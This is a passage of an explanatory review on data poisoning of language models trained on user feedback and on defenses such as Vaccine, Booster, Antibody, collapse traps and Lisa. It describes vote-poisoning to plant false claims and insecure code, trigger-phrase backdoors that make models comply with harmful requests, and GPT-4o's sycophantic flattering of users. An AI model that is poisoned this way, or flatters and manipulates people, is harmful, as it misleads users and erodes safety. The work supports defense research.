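The attack is possible because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes lead the model to make a false claim, then upvotes the false claim and downvotes the correct answer. The model later trains on these votes along with those of other users. The attack succeeds if the model then makes the false claim in response to an ordinary question that contains none of the attacker's wording.

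Most of the experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a training method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. KTO compares the model in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, with a frozen reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, this difference is zero at the start and becomes positive once training has made the answer more likely. With *f* = 1 for an upvote and *f* = −1 for a downvote, the loss for one vote is

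$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0(x)\,]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, *z*<sub>0</sub> is the average of *r* over the model's own answers to the prompt, and β sets how quickly further votes lose their effect. Training lowers the loss by making upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. As an answer's probability moves away from its probability under the reference model, the curve of σ flattens and each further vote changes the model less.

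The flattening comes late at β = 0.1, the value Hillel and colleagues used. Suppose training has made each token of a 20-token answer 2.7 times as likely, so that *r* is about 20. If *z*<sub>0</sub> stays near zero, another upvote still pushes about 42% as hard as the first. KTO's built-in comparison with a reference model did not prevent the attack at this setting.

They trained LoRA adapters for Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, and checked the results on a Qwen model of the same size. Ordinary feedback came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. In the main runs, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples.

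| False content | Poisoned examples | Training method | Chosen in two-choice questions | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 5% → 51% or 65% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 34% → 81% | No clear effect |
| Fake financial news | 100, plus 10,000 clean | KTO | 34% → 73% | – |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 53% after training | 60% after training |
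| Invented animals | 200 of 2,000 | DPO | 11% | 5% |

For the invented animals, the model chose the false statement 51% of the time after the basic attack, and 65% when the attacker's prompts also included questions like those in the test. Scores on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed.

### Why unrelated votes do not cancel the attack

Each vote changes the model's weights in a direction that depends on the vote's content, so 10,000 honest votes won't necessarily drown out 100 malicious ones. The malicious votes all push the weights toward the same false headline, while an honest vote on a pasta recipe pushes them in a different direction. Hillel and colleagues hypothesize that most clean feedback is nearly orthogonal to the attack (at right angles to it, so that it neither helps nor hinders), but they did not measure the directions.

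The arithmetic of training points the same way. Suppose a provider goes once through *N* examples in batches of size *B*, with learning rate η. It takes *N*/*B* steps. If a fraction *p* of the examples is poisoned, with average gradient *g*<sub>h</sub>, their total contribution to the change in weights has size

$$\frac{N}{B}\cdot\eta\cdot p\,g_h = \frac{\eta}{B}\,n_h\,g_h$$

where *n*<sub>h</sub> = *pN* is the number of poisoned examples. The size of the whole dataset cancels out. Doubling the clean data halves the attacker's share of each step, but the provider then takes twice as many steps. This simplifies real training, where gradients change along the way and most optimizers rescale them.

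The result depends on the provider taking more steps as the data grows. If the provider instead averages all the feedback into one large step at the same learning rate, *B* = *N* and the attacker's contribution depends on the share *p*. Composer's loop uses large batches because its rewards are noisy, and these batches might also limit what a small group of attackers could do. A higher learning rate would remove some of that protection, and Cursor has not published how many steps it takes per cycle.

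Honest votes could still counteract an attack if they were on the same subject. The clean data in these experiments was general and contained little about the attacker's targets. Many users of a popular product ask about the stock market, and some would downvote a false report of a crash. Far fewer ask about an obscure company or a rarely used programming library. Refusals may be poorly protected too, because ordinary users seldom make seriously harmful requests and so seldom upvote a refusal of one.

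### Limits of the voting experiments

The basic attack raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement about the invented animal from 5% to 51%, about what random guessing between two options would produce. The attack removed the model's ability to reject the false statement but did not produce a clear preference for it. The 65% result shows some preference, and the results for financial news show a stronger one, although in that test the model already chose the false headline 34% of the time without poisoned data.

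The open-ended tests are closer to how people use a chatbot, and in them the attack mostly failed to plant invented facts and news. Hillel and colleagues tried up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% poisoned, and the model reverted to the answers it would have given before training. The false content appeared only when they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and then in 16% of answers. An attacker who supplied half of all feedback would have far more influence than one user among many. Some of the gap between the two kinds of test may also come from different training settings. For open-ended answers, the researchers lowered the learning rate and made three passes over the data, partly to keep the model from collapsing.

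Insecure code was the exception. After training with 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code that didn't check a website's security certificate in 60% of open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows. If they are right, refusals may also be easy to remove, because a safety-trained model usually still has the knowledge it declines to share. Test-time training needed only short agreeable openings to bring that knowledge out, but none of the voting experiments tested whether refusals could be removed.

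The attack was much less effective with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of single votes. The model chose the false statement in 11% of two-choice questions and produced it in 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. DPO does not fully block the attack, but these results are not evidence that the training method makes little difference.

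The researchers also simulated the feedback logs, assembling prompts, answers and votes in a program instead of running the attack on a live service. In a separate test, GPT-5 produced the false content 43% of the time when prompted, compared with 47% for Qwen and 68% for Zephyr. The prompting part of the attack can therefore work on a much stronger model, but the researchers trained only 7B models on the feedback. A commercial service might also discard suspicious feedback before training or limit how much any account can vote.

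### The number of poisoned examples

The 73% result came from a dataset with about 1% of its examples poisoned. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, 100 votes would be a much smaller share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller shares in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but their attacker was more powerful because it could write the training text.

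The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The documents taught a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Here the trigger made the model produce gibberish. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents the attack failed, so it seems to require a minimum number of documents, at least for this behavior.

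The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are closer to the loss of refusals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. For Llama, they made a single pass over the data with a fixed batch size and a constant learning rate. Under these conditions, the size of the dataset cancels out in the formula above.

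They also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior. An attacker can spread the examples over many such steps when a shared model updates several times a day.

But a trigger makes the attacker's job easier, because clean data almost never contains the trigger phrase and so almost nothing in training counteracts the backdoor. Without a trigger, an attacker who wants the model to comply with everyone's harmful requests has to overcome any alignment data the provider mixes in, and the near-constant number of poisoned examples may not hold in that case. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Since a live loop never stops training, an attack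 on it might fade unless the attacker kept voting. How quickly it would fade is unknown, and in Souly and colleagues' tests the rate varied with how they inserted the poison.

### Harm from honest feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

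OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main reward is 1 point higher for a candid answer than for a flattering one, while the reward from users' votes is 2 points higher for the flattering answer. If votes make up a quarter of the total reward, training favors the candid answer by 0.25 points. If they make up half, training favors the flattering answer by 0.5 points, even though neither answer's ratings have changed.

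OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the votes. Changes to how the model used memory and newer data may also have contributed. The episode is therefore good evidence that a shared update can cause harm without an attacker, but weaker evidence of how much harm user feedback caused.

OpenAI had far more time for checks than a five-hour cycle allows. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and A/B test and launched it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they could miss a model that refuses harmful requests but encourages someone to make a reckless decision.

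OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when A/B test results look good.

At Composer's fastest pace, a company could release nine versions in the two days it took OpenAI to recognize the problem. Each version would train on users' reactions to the previous one, so a flaw that users liked could grow with every cycle. Restoring an old version would stop the harm, but the company would also have to find out which of the nine was still safe and discard the feedback collected after that version.

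Unlike poisoned data, the GPT-4o votes came from ordinary people who liked the answers they upvoted, which limits many defenses. There was no attacker's account to close and no small group of outliers to remove, and a filter that treats the majority's behavior as normal would have kept the votes.

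## Vaccine and Booster, which prepare a model for later training

A provider that cannot tell which inputs will damage its model can still try to make the model more resistant to them. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed Vaccine and Booster to do this during the alignment stage of a fine-tuning service.

### Vaccine

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called hidden embeddings. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) measured how these embeddings change when a model is fine-tuned on partly harmful data. They ran the same alignment data through the model before and after fine-tuning and calculated the distance between the two sets of embeddings. The distance grew with the share of harmful data, an effect they named harmful embedding drift.

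In an ordinarily aligned model, the drift began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, and the loss on the alignment data began to rise after about 1,500. Huang and colleagues conclude that drift causes the model to stop refusing, because shifted embeddings may no longer carry the right information about the request. The order of events fits this explanation, but the same change in the weights could also have caused both the drift and the higher loss.

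Vaccine trains the model to keep refusing even when something shifts its embeddings:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho}\ f_\epsilon(w)$$

Here *w* stands for the weights, and *f*<sub>ε</sub>(*w*) is the average loss on the alignment data after adding a shift ε to the embeddings in every layer. The number ρ limits the combined size of the shifts. The inner part of the formula finds the shift that most weakens the safe answers, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low despite that shift.

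Each training step takes two forward and backward passes. In the first, the model computes its loss on a batch of alignment data and works backward to find how the loss depends on the embeddings. This gives a gradient *g*<sub>l</sub> for each layer *l*, and the worst shift for that layer is approximately

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|(g_1,\dots,g_L)\|}$$

In a model with only two layers and gradients of size 3 and 4, their combined size would be 5, so ρ = 2 would give shifts of size 1.2 and 1.6. The second pass runs the same batch with the shifts added, and its gradient updates the weights. The shifts are used only during this training.

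Calculating the direction of the shift worked better than choosing it at random. One setting with random shifts gave a harmful score of 56.0% and a task accuracy of 73.8%, while calculated shifts with ρ = 2 gave 49.0% and 93.6%. The extra pass roughly doubled the time for each alignment step on Llama-2-7B, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and used almost no extra memory.

In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mostly film-review sentences from SST2, for 4,000 steps. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 48.2% with Vaccine and 55.2% with ordinary alignment, while task accuracy was 93.8% and 94.4%, respectively. At a ratio of 0.2, the harmful scores were 56.6% and 60.0%. These gains are modest, and the Vaccine model already had a harmful score of 43.8% before fine-tuning. The longest runs, on school mathematics problems, lasted 50,000 steps and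 ended with harmful scores of 65.0% for Vaccine and 68.4% for ordinary alignment.

### Booster

Vaccine uses only alignment data. Booster also uses a set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and simulates what an attacker's training would do. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, minimize

$$f(w) + \lambda\left[h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right]$$

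The first term, *f*(*w*), is the loss on the alignment data. *h*(*w*) is the loss on the harmful data, which is high when the model is unlikely to produce the harmful answers in that data. Moving the weights against its gradient, ∇*h*(*w*), makes those answers more likely. Dividing by the gradient's length gives every simulated step the same size, α. The expression in brackets is the fall in harmful loss caused by one simulated step of harmful training, and λ sets how strongly Booster penalizes that fall. The main experiments used λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

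This objective requires the harmful loss to fall slowly but doesn't directly require it to be high. The Booster model began fine-tuning with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary model, but its loss fell more slowly and was higher after 2,000 steps.

Booster needs three forward and backward passes per alignment step. The first computes the gradient of *f* on a batch of alignment data, and the second computes the gradient of *h* on a batch of harmful data. Booster then takes the simulated harmful step and computes the gradient of *h* again from the new position. The actual update combines all three:

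$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left[\nabla f(w) + \lambda\big(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(w')\big)\right]$$

Here η is the learning rate and *w*′ stands for the weights after the simulated step. An exact calculation would also need second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so Booster leaves them out. Alignment with Booster took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used about 8.5 gigabytes more memory. Later fine-tuning took six minutes with or without Booster.

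Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 SST2 examples and 2,000 fine-tuning steps.

| Harmful ratio | Ordinary alignment, harmful score | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.15 | 49.3% | 44.1% | 14.2% |
| 0.2 | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

Average task accuracy was 90.4% with ordinary alignment, 92.9% with Vaccine and 93.0% with Booster, so the better protection did not reduce accuracy on the customer's task. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, Booster also lowered the harmful score of two newer models, from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2-7B.

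It did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions and the task closest to ordinary chat. Its harmful score there was 36.7%, compared with 40.7% for ordinary alignment. That run was also much longer, at about 7,000 steps, so the kind of data or the amount of training could explain the result.

Booster needs few harmful examples from the provider. With 50 examples, the harmful score after the attack was 5.1%, about the same as with 5,000, but with 20 it was 54.0%. The provider's examples did not overlap with the attacker's, but both came from the same collection, so the result does not show that 50 examples would protect a model against kinds of harm the provider had not thought of.

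### How much time a slower fall buys

As a toy example, suppose a model stops refusing once its harmful loss has fallen by 1.0. If each harmful step lowers the loss by 0.10, the model stops refusing after 10 steps. If preparation halves the fall to 0.05 per step, the model stops refusing after 20 steps, so the attack takes longer but still succeeds if training continues.

Booster's results with larger datasets look similar. Huang and colleagues held the harmful ratio at 0.1 and increased the number of examples, which also increased the number of steps.

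| Examples | Steps | Ordinary alignment, harmful score | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

The ordinary model reached 33.7% after 2,000 steps, and the Booster model reached almost the same score after 4,000. By this measure, Booster roughly doubled the amount of training the model could withstand. Vaccine's advantage was nearly gone after 5,000 steps.

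If a model never stops training on user inputs, a defense that doubles the time it takes to remove the model's refusals only delays their loss, for example from one month to two.

Preparation could matter much more if something else restored part of the lost safety between harmful steps. In the toy example, suppose that training on alignment data raises the harmful loss by 0.06 for every harmful step. The unprepared model's harmful loss still falls by a net 0.04 per step, so the model fails after 25 steps. The prepared model's harmful loss falls by 0.05 and then rises by 0.06, so the model need not fail at all.

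Nobody appears to have measured this balance on live updates, but Huang and colleagues combined Vaccine with a penalty, applied during fine-tuning, on changes to weights that matter for the model's earlier training. On SST2, a moderate penalty lowered the harmful score from 48.2% to 44.6%, close to the 43.8% before fine-tuning, and reduced task accuracy by 1.6 points. The same penalty did not help on school mathematics. A much stronger one lowered the harmful score there to 42.8% but also reduced task accuracy from 20.2% to 6.2%, so restoring safety during training can also stop the model from learning.

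### Antibody

Antibody (Nguyen et al., ICLR 2026) combines preparation with a defense that acts during fine-tuning. In the alignment stage, it searches for weights where the harmful loss is flat, meaning that no small change to them lowers the loss by much. Its update differs from Booster's only in that Antibody adjusts the strength of the flatness term at every step.

During fine-tuning, Antibody asks how much likelier the model is to give the answer *y* in the training data than a standard refusal *y*<sub>r</sub>. For each example *i* in a batch, it computes a score and turns it into a weight:

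$$r_i = \log\frac{P(y_i \mid x_i)}{P(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad v_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

A well-aligned model is more likely to refuse harmful requests than to comply, so harmful examples get low scores and have little influence on the update. The setting τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1, the weights in a batch of one benign example scoring 2 and one harmful example scoring −1 would be about 95% and 5%.

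Nguyen and colleagues also added a third part to the alignment stage to train the model to keep preferring refusals after a simulated harmful step. This helps the scores stay useful if the model starts to drift.

The experiments compared the methods on Llama-2-7B with a harmful ratio of 0.2. They included Lisa, which alternates between user data and alignment data during fine-tuning.

| Method | School mathematics, harmful score | School mathematics, task accuracy | General instructions, harmful score | Average harmful score, four tasks |
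|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9% | 10.9% | 39.5% | 33.6% |
| Vaccine | 23.6% | 11.7% | 55.9% | 40.9% |
| Lisa | 5.9% | 9.2% | 11.4% | 15.3% |
| Booster | 9.1% | 16.3% | 36.9% | 19.0% |
| Antibody | 1.2% | 15.1% | 24.2% | 7.0% |

Antibody had the best average, but Lisa did better on general instructions. Vaccine did worse on average than ordinary alignment, so its benefit looks unreliable across setups.

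Most of Antibody's advantage over Booster seems to come from what it does during fine-tuning. In the mathematics test, its flatness term alone lowered the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%, which is worse than Booster's 9.1%. Adding the weights lowered the score to 4.4%, and adding the third part lowered it to 1.2%.

Nguyen and colleagues also increased the number of passes over the data from 10 to 100 (roughly 6,000 steps). Booster's harmful score rose considerably, while Antibody's stayed below 10%. Antibody's result is encouraging for long-running training, but the model saw the same 1,000 examples in every pass, whereas a live stream supplies new ones.

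The weights would also fail in some live updates, because the weights in each batch always add up to 1. An update on a single example gives that example full weight, however harmful it is. In a batch of five harmful examples with similar scores, each gets about a fifth of the weight, as in ordinary training. A provider could instead skip any example that scores below a fixed threshold, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

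### Prepared models under live updates

No published experiment appears to have tested Vaccine, Booster or Antibody under test-time training or on a stream of live updates. Antonelli and colleagues attacked standard instruction-tuned models, so their results do not show how well a prepared model would resist. They argue that safe deployment will eventually require "dynamic alignment", safety training that accounts for later weight changes. Booster is an early attempt at this, although it accounts for only one training step ahead.

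Because Vaccine and Booster prepare the model before later training, they add no delay to an update and do not inspect users' inputs. They also do not need a complete dataset or a single owner, and a provider can load thousands of personal adapters onto one prepared model.

A defense that delays harmful fine-tuning fits temporary updates particularly well. The service restores the prepared weights after every answer, so the protection only has to last for the few training steps that the service takes on each request.

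The fine-tuning experiments do not show whether it would last even that long. In one of them, 200 steps on purely harmful data raised the harmful score of an ordinarily aligned Gemma-2-9B to only 7.1%. Antonelli and colleagues broke most of their smaller models in one or two steps, and the two largest in about five. They used other models and a stricter measure, but the learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster's harmful score rose rapidly with the learning rate. A provider would have to test a prepared model at the exact settings it planned to use.

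Personal and shared updates are harder to protect because each one moves the model further from the weights that the provider prepared. Booster ensures that harmful loss falls slowly near those weights, but its objective doesn't ensure this thousands of steps later. The provider could repeat the preparation periodically, perhaps overnight. Booster took less than two hours on a 7-billion-parameter model, but a commercial model would need far more computing power. Repeating the preparation might also erase some of what the model had learned from its users, and no experiment here measures how much.

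Booster's simulated step may not resemble live training either, because it imitates supervised training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Prompt-only test-time training uses no answers, and a system like Composer learns from rewards, so both push the weights in directions that Booster did not simulate. Vaccine doesn't depend on a particular attack in the same way, but Huang and colleagues list its weak extension to reinforcement learning from human feedback as a limitation.

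### Collapse traps

A collapse trap accepts that harmful training will change the model and tries to make the result useless. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, note that a model can quickly relearn harmful behavior by using its general abilities, so they arrange for harmful training to destroy those abilities. Their alignment objective is

$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\ D_{\text{general}}\big)$$

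The first term is ordinary alignment. The second is the collapse loss on general conversations, measured after a simulated harmful step like Booster's. This loss is low when the model predicts the same fixed token whatever the conversation is about. Training therefore produces a model that works normally, but that further training toward harm also pushes toward repeating that token. In one example, a model trained on harmful data began an answer with "There are no" and then repeated "error" until the answer ended.

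Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on 500 harmful examples with no benign data. The harmful score was 65.5% with ordinary alignment, close to that with Booster, 58.0% with Vaccine, and 11.3% with CTRAP. After purely benign fine-tuning, CTRAP's accuracy was about the same as ordinary alignment's, so benign data did not seem to trigger its trap.

SEAM, a similar method by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, works on the directions of the gradients. During alignment, it trains the model so that the gradient for harmful data, *g*<sub>h</sub>, and the gradient for benign data, *g*<sub>b</sub>, point in opposite directions. A training step of size η on harmful data changes the benign loss by about

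$$-\eta\, g_b \cdot g_h$$

When the gradients are opposed, their dot product is negative, so training that lowers the harmful loss raises the benign loss and makes the model worse at benign tasks. SEAM adds another term that raises the initial harmful loss, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process.

Wang and colleagues trained a protected Llama-2-7B on 1,000 harmful examples at several learning rates. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks, their measure of general ability, was about 51% before the attack. At the highest learning rate, the score fell to 26.6% and the model produced strings of unconnected words. At lower rates, the model stayed usable and continued to refuse.

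They also tried much smaller learning rates over many more steps, which is the closest test here to a slow stream of harmful updates. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps roughly measures how much training took place.

| Steps | Learning rate | Rate × steps | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.00005 | 0.0125 | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 2,500 | 0.000005 | 0.0125 | 9.7% | 40.5% |
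| 12,500 | 0.000001 | 0.0125 | 9.9% | 39.2% |
| 250 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.0% | 26.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.0% | 25.7% |

Runs with the same product ended with similar general ability, even when one took 50 or 200 times as many steps as another. The trap still worked when harmful training was spread over thousands of tiny updates. In a shared model, small harmful updates could therefore add up until the model no longer worked for anyone.

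### One hostile user and a shared trap

A customer who triggers a collapse trap in a fine-tuning service ruins only their own copy of the model, and the same is true of a personal update. With a temporary update, the damage lasts for only one answer. That makes a trap quite attractive there, but nobody has shown that it would work within a few training steps.

If a shared model contains a trap, one hostile user's attack on its safety could damage the whole service. How easily this could happen depends on the rest of the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into benign ones at a harmful ratio of 0.2, SEAM's general ability was almost unchanged at 50.8%. Its harmfulness was 9.5%, while the unprotected model's rose to 76.6%.

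The opposed gradients offer an explanation. Suppose that *g*<sub>h</sub> is exactly the reverse of *g*<sub>b</sub>. A mixture with a harmful ratio *p* then has the gradient

$$p\,g_h + (1-p)\,g_b = (1-2p)\,g_b$$

At *p* = 0.2 this is 0.6*g*<sub>b</sub>, so the model still improves on ordinary tasks, but more slowly. A single user among thousands would struggle to reverse the direction. However, real gradients are never exactly opposed, and *g*<sub>b</sub> will be small for a model that has already learned most of what it can from ordinary data. Ordinary traffic would then do less to cancel the harmful part. Yi and colleagues saw CTRAP begin to activate on mixed data too, but more gradually than on purely harmful data.

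A sudden collapse would be easy to notice. Even a company with no safety tests would probably withhold a model that repeats a single word, because it would fail ordinary tests such as a coding benchmark, which a model that has lost its refusals can still pass. A slow decline could go unnoticed if each release was only slightly worse than the last. The hostile user could also force the company to discard updates by repeatedly spoiling them.

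Repairing a model after a full collapse is unrealistic. Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model for 50 passes over 10,000 new examples, and its general ability rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. A company would have to return to an earlier version and lose everything the model had learned since.

Innocent users seem less likely to cause a collapse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless requests that sounded sensitive. Its general ability did not fall, and it still refused 98% of unsafe requests in a separate test.

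### Durability studies and the defenders' reply

The developers of a defense usually choose the attacks they test it against. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated such tests for two other methods that prepare a model in advance, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text toward random noise. TAR trains the model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards.

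Small changes to the tests often made the defenses much less effective. Shuffling the training data was enough in some runs, as was running the same attack with different software or slightly changing the training settings. The original RepNoise tests had no randomness, so they could not show how much results varied between runs. Qi and colleagues did not test Vaccine or Booster, but their finding about shuffling matters for any live system because a provider cannot control the order in which users send inputs.

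Protection against harmful training also doesn't guarantee protection against harmful prompts. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers from protected models without fine-tuning them. Attack success rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the test. The models still had the harmful knowledge, and the defenses had mainly made it harder to reach through training.

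The defenders reply that imperfect protection is still useful. In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues describe the failures of TAR and RepNoise as corner cases and argue that research on such defenses should continue. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, likewise calls progress on the problem tractable. Qi and colleagues partly agree. They asked whether a defense stops every attacker who has full control of a model, and they grant that a defense that fails this test may still make attacks harder for the average attacker.

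A company that trains on its users' inputs controls the learning rate and the number of steps, so it faces a weaker attacker than Qi and colleagues had in mind. It also has to worry about accidental damage, and even a moderate delay could help with that. But the argument about costs is less convincing for live updates. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* breaks the cost of an attack into the number of fine-tuning steps and the price of each one. In a live system the provider pays for the training, so a defense that doubles the number of steps may do little more than make a patient attacker wait longer.

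The post also notes a lack of rigorous studies of how the number of steps changes with model size. Most experiments on Vaccine, Booster and the collapse traps used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest commercial models.

Better tests would follow a model throughout its training. *TamperTest*, a benchmarking framework, measures safety and general ability during the entire fine-tuning run, while most evaluations measure them only before and after. This can distinguish two defenses that have the same final score when one fails after 100 steps and the other after 10,000. A provider that updates its model continuously would need measurements from the whole run to decide how often to restore the model or prepare it again.

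## Lisa and other ways of mixing safety data into updates

A provider can also restore a model's refusals during training by adding alignment data to the users' data. Every update then trains the model toward both safe answers and the users' examples.

### Plain mixing

In the simplest version, the provider shuffles alignment examples into the training set and trains as usual. If the set holds *n* user examples and *m* alignment examples, one pass in batches of size *B* changes the weights by roughly

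$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\,\big(n\,g_u + m\,g_s\big)$$

Here η is the learning rate, *g*<sub>u</sub> is the average gradient for the user examples, and *g*<sub>s</sub> is the average for the alignment examples. The alignment examples keep the same relative influence on the update only if *m* grows in proportion to *n*. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which alignment data equal to 5% of the user data was enough. At that ratio, an upload of 5,000 examples needs 250 alignment examples, and a million conversations need 50,000. The provider can repeat old examples instead of writing new ones, but training on them still takes computation.

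Good alignment data is also hard to get. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) notes that collecting it often takes manual work, and that too much of it makes a model reject harmless requests. A company that builds on another firm's open-weight model, as Cursor did, may not have the original data at all. *GR-SAP* (2026) replaces the original data by having the safety-trained model answer a set of requests and mixing those answers into the training data.

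More alignment data does not always make a model safer. In *DataRx* (2026), raising the share of safe examples from the public BeaverTails dataset made safety worse. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset helped a lot, but adding more sometimes raised the rate of harmful answers again. One possible reason is that the examples covered too narrow a range of risks.

### Lisa's two phases

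*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains on the two kinds of data in separate steps. It aims to minimize *f*(*w*) + *h*(*w*), where *f* is the loss on the alignment data and *h* is now the loss on the user data. Training takes *K*<sub>1</sub> steps on alignment data, then *K*<sub>2</sub> steps on user data, and repeats the cycle.

Alternation alone protected the model less when the safety phase was shorter. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film-review sentences with a harmful ratio of 0.1, in cycles of 1,000 steps. The harmful score was 37.3% with 900 alignment steps per cycle, 46.0% with 500, 48.4% with 100, and 51.6% with none. A provider would much prefer a short safety phase, because alignment steps teach the model nothing about the customer's task.

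During 900 steps on user data, the weights move toward a point that suits only that data, and 100 steps on safety data cannot move them back. Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the weights at the end of each phase and found it was smallest when the safety phase was longest. With short safety phases, the gradient of the combined loss shrank at first and then grew again, which suggests that training was not converging on weights that suited both datasets.

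Lisa adds a penalty, called a proximal term, on the distance from the point where the other phase ended:

$$\text{Alignment phase:}\quad \min_w\ \Big[f(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\|w - w_{\text{user}}\|^2\Big]$$

$$\text{User phase:}\quad \min_w\ \Big[h(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\,\|w - w_{\text{align}}\|^2\Big]$$

Here *w*<sub>user</sub> is the weights at the end of the last user phase, and *w*<sub>align</sub> is the weights at the end of the last alignment phase. Each phase starts from the weights where the other one stopped. The penalty pulls the weights back toward that starting point, more strongly the farther they move, and a larger ρ makes the pull stronger.

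A toy model with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the alignment loss is *w*²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the user loss is (*w* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. The best compromise is 0.5. If each phase runs until it settles and there is no penalty, the weight jumps back and forth between 0 and 1. The provider serves the model after a user phase, when the weight is 1, the same as it would be without alignment data. With a penalty strength of ρ = 1, the weight eventually alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and with ρ = 10, between about 0.48 and 0.52.

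Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, training converges to weights where the two pulls cancel, if ρ exceeds a constant that measures how sharply the gradients change. The model is not necessarily safe at those weights.

In the main tests, Lisa used 100 alignment steps for every 900 user steps, with ρ = 1. The results below are averages over five harmful ratios from 0 to 0.3, with 5,000 examples each.

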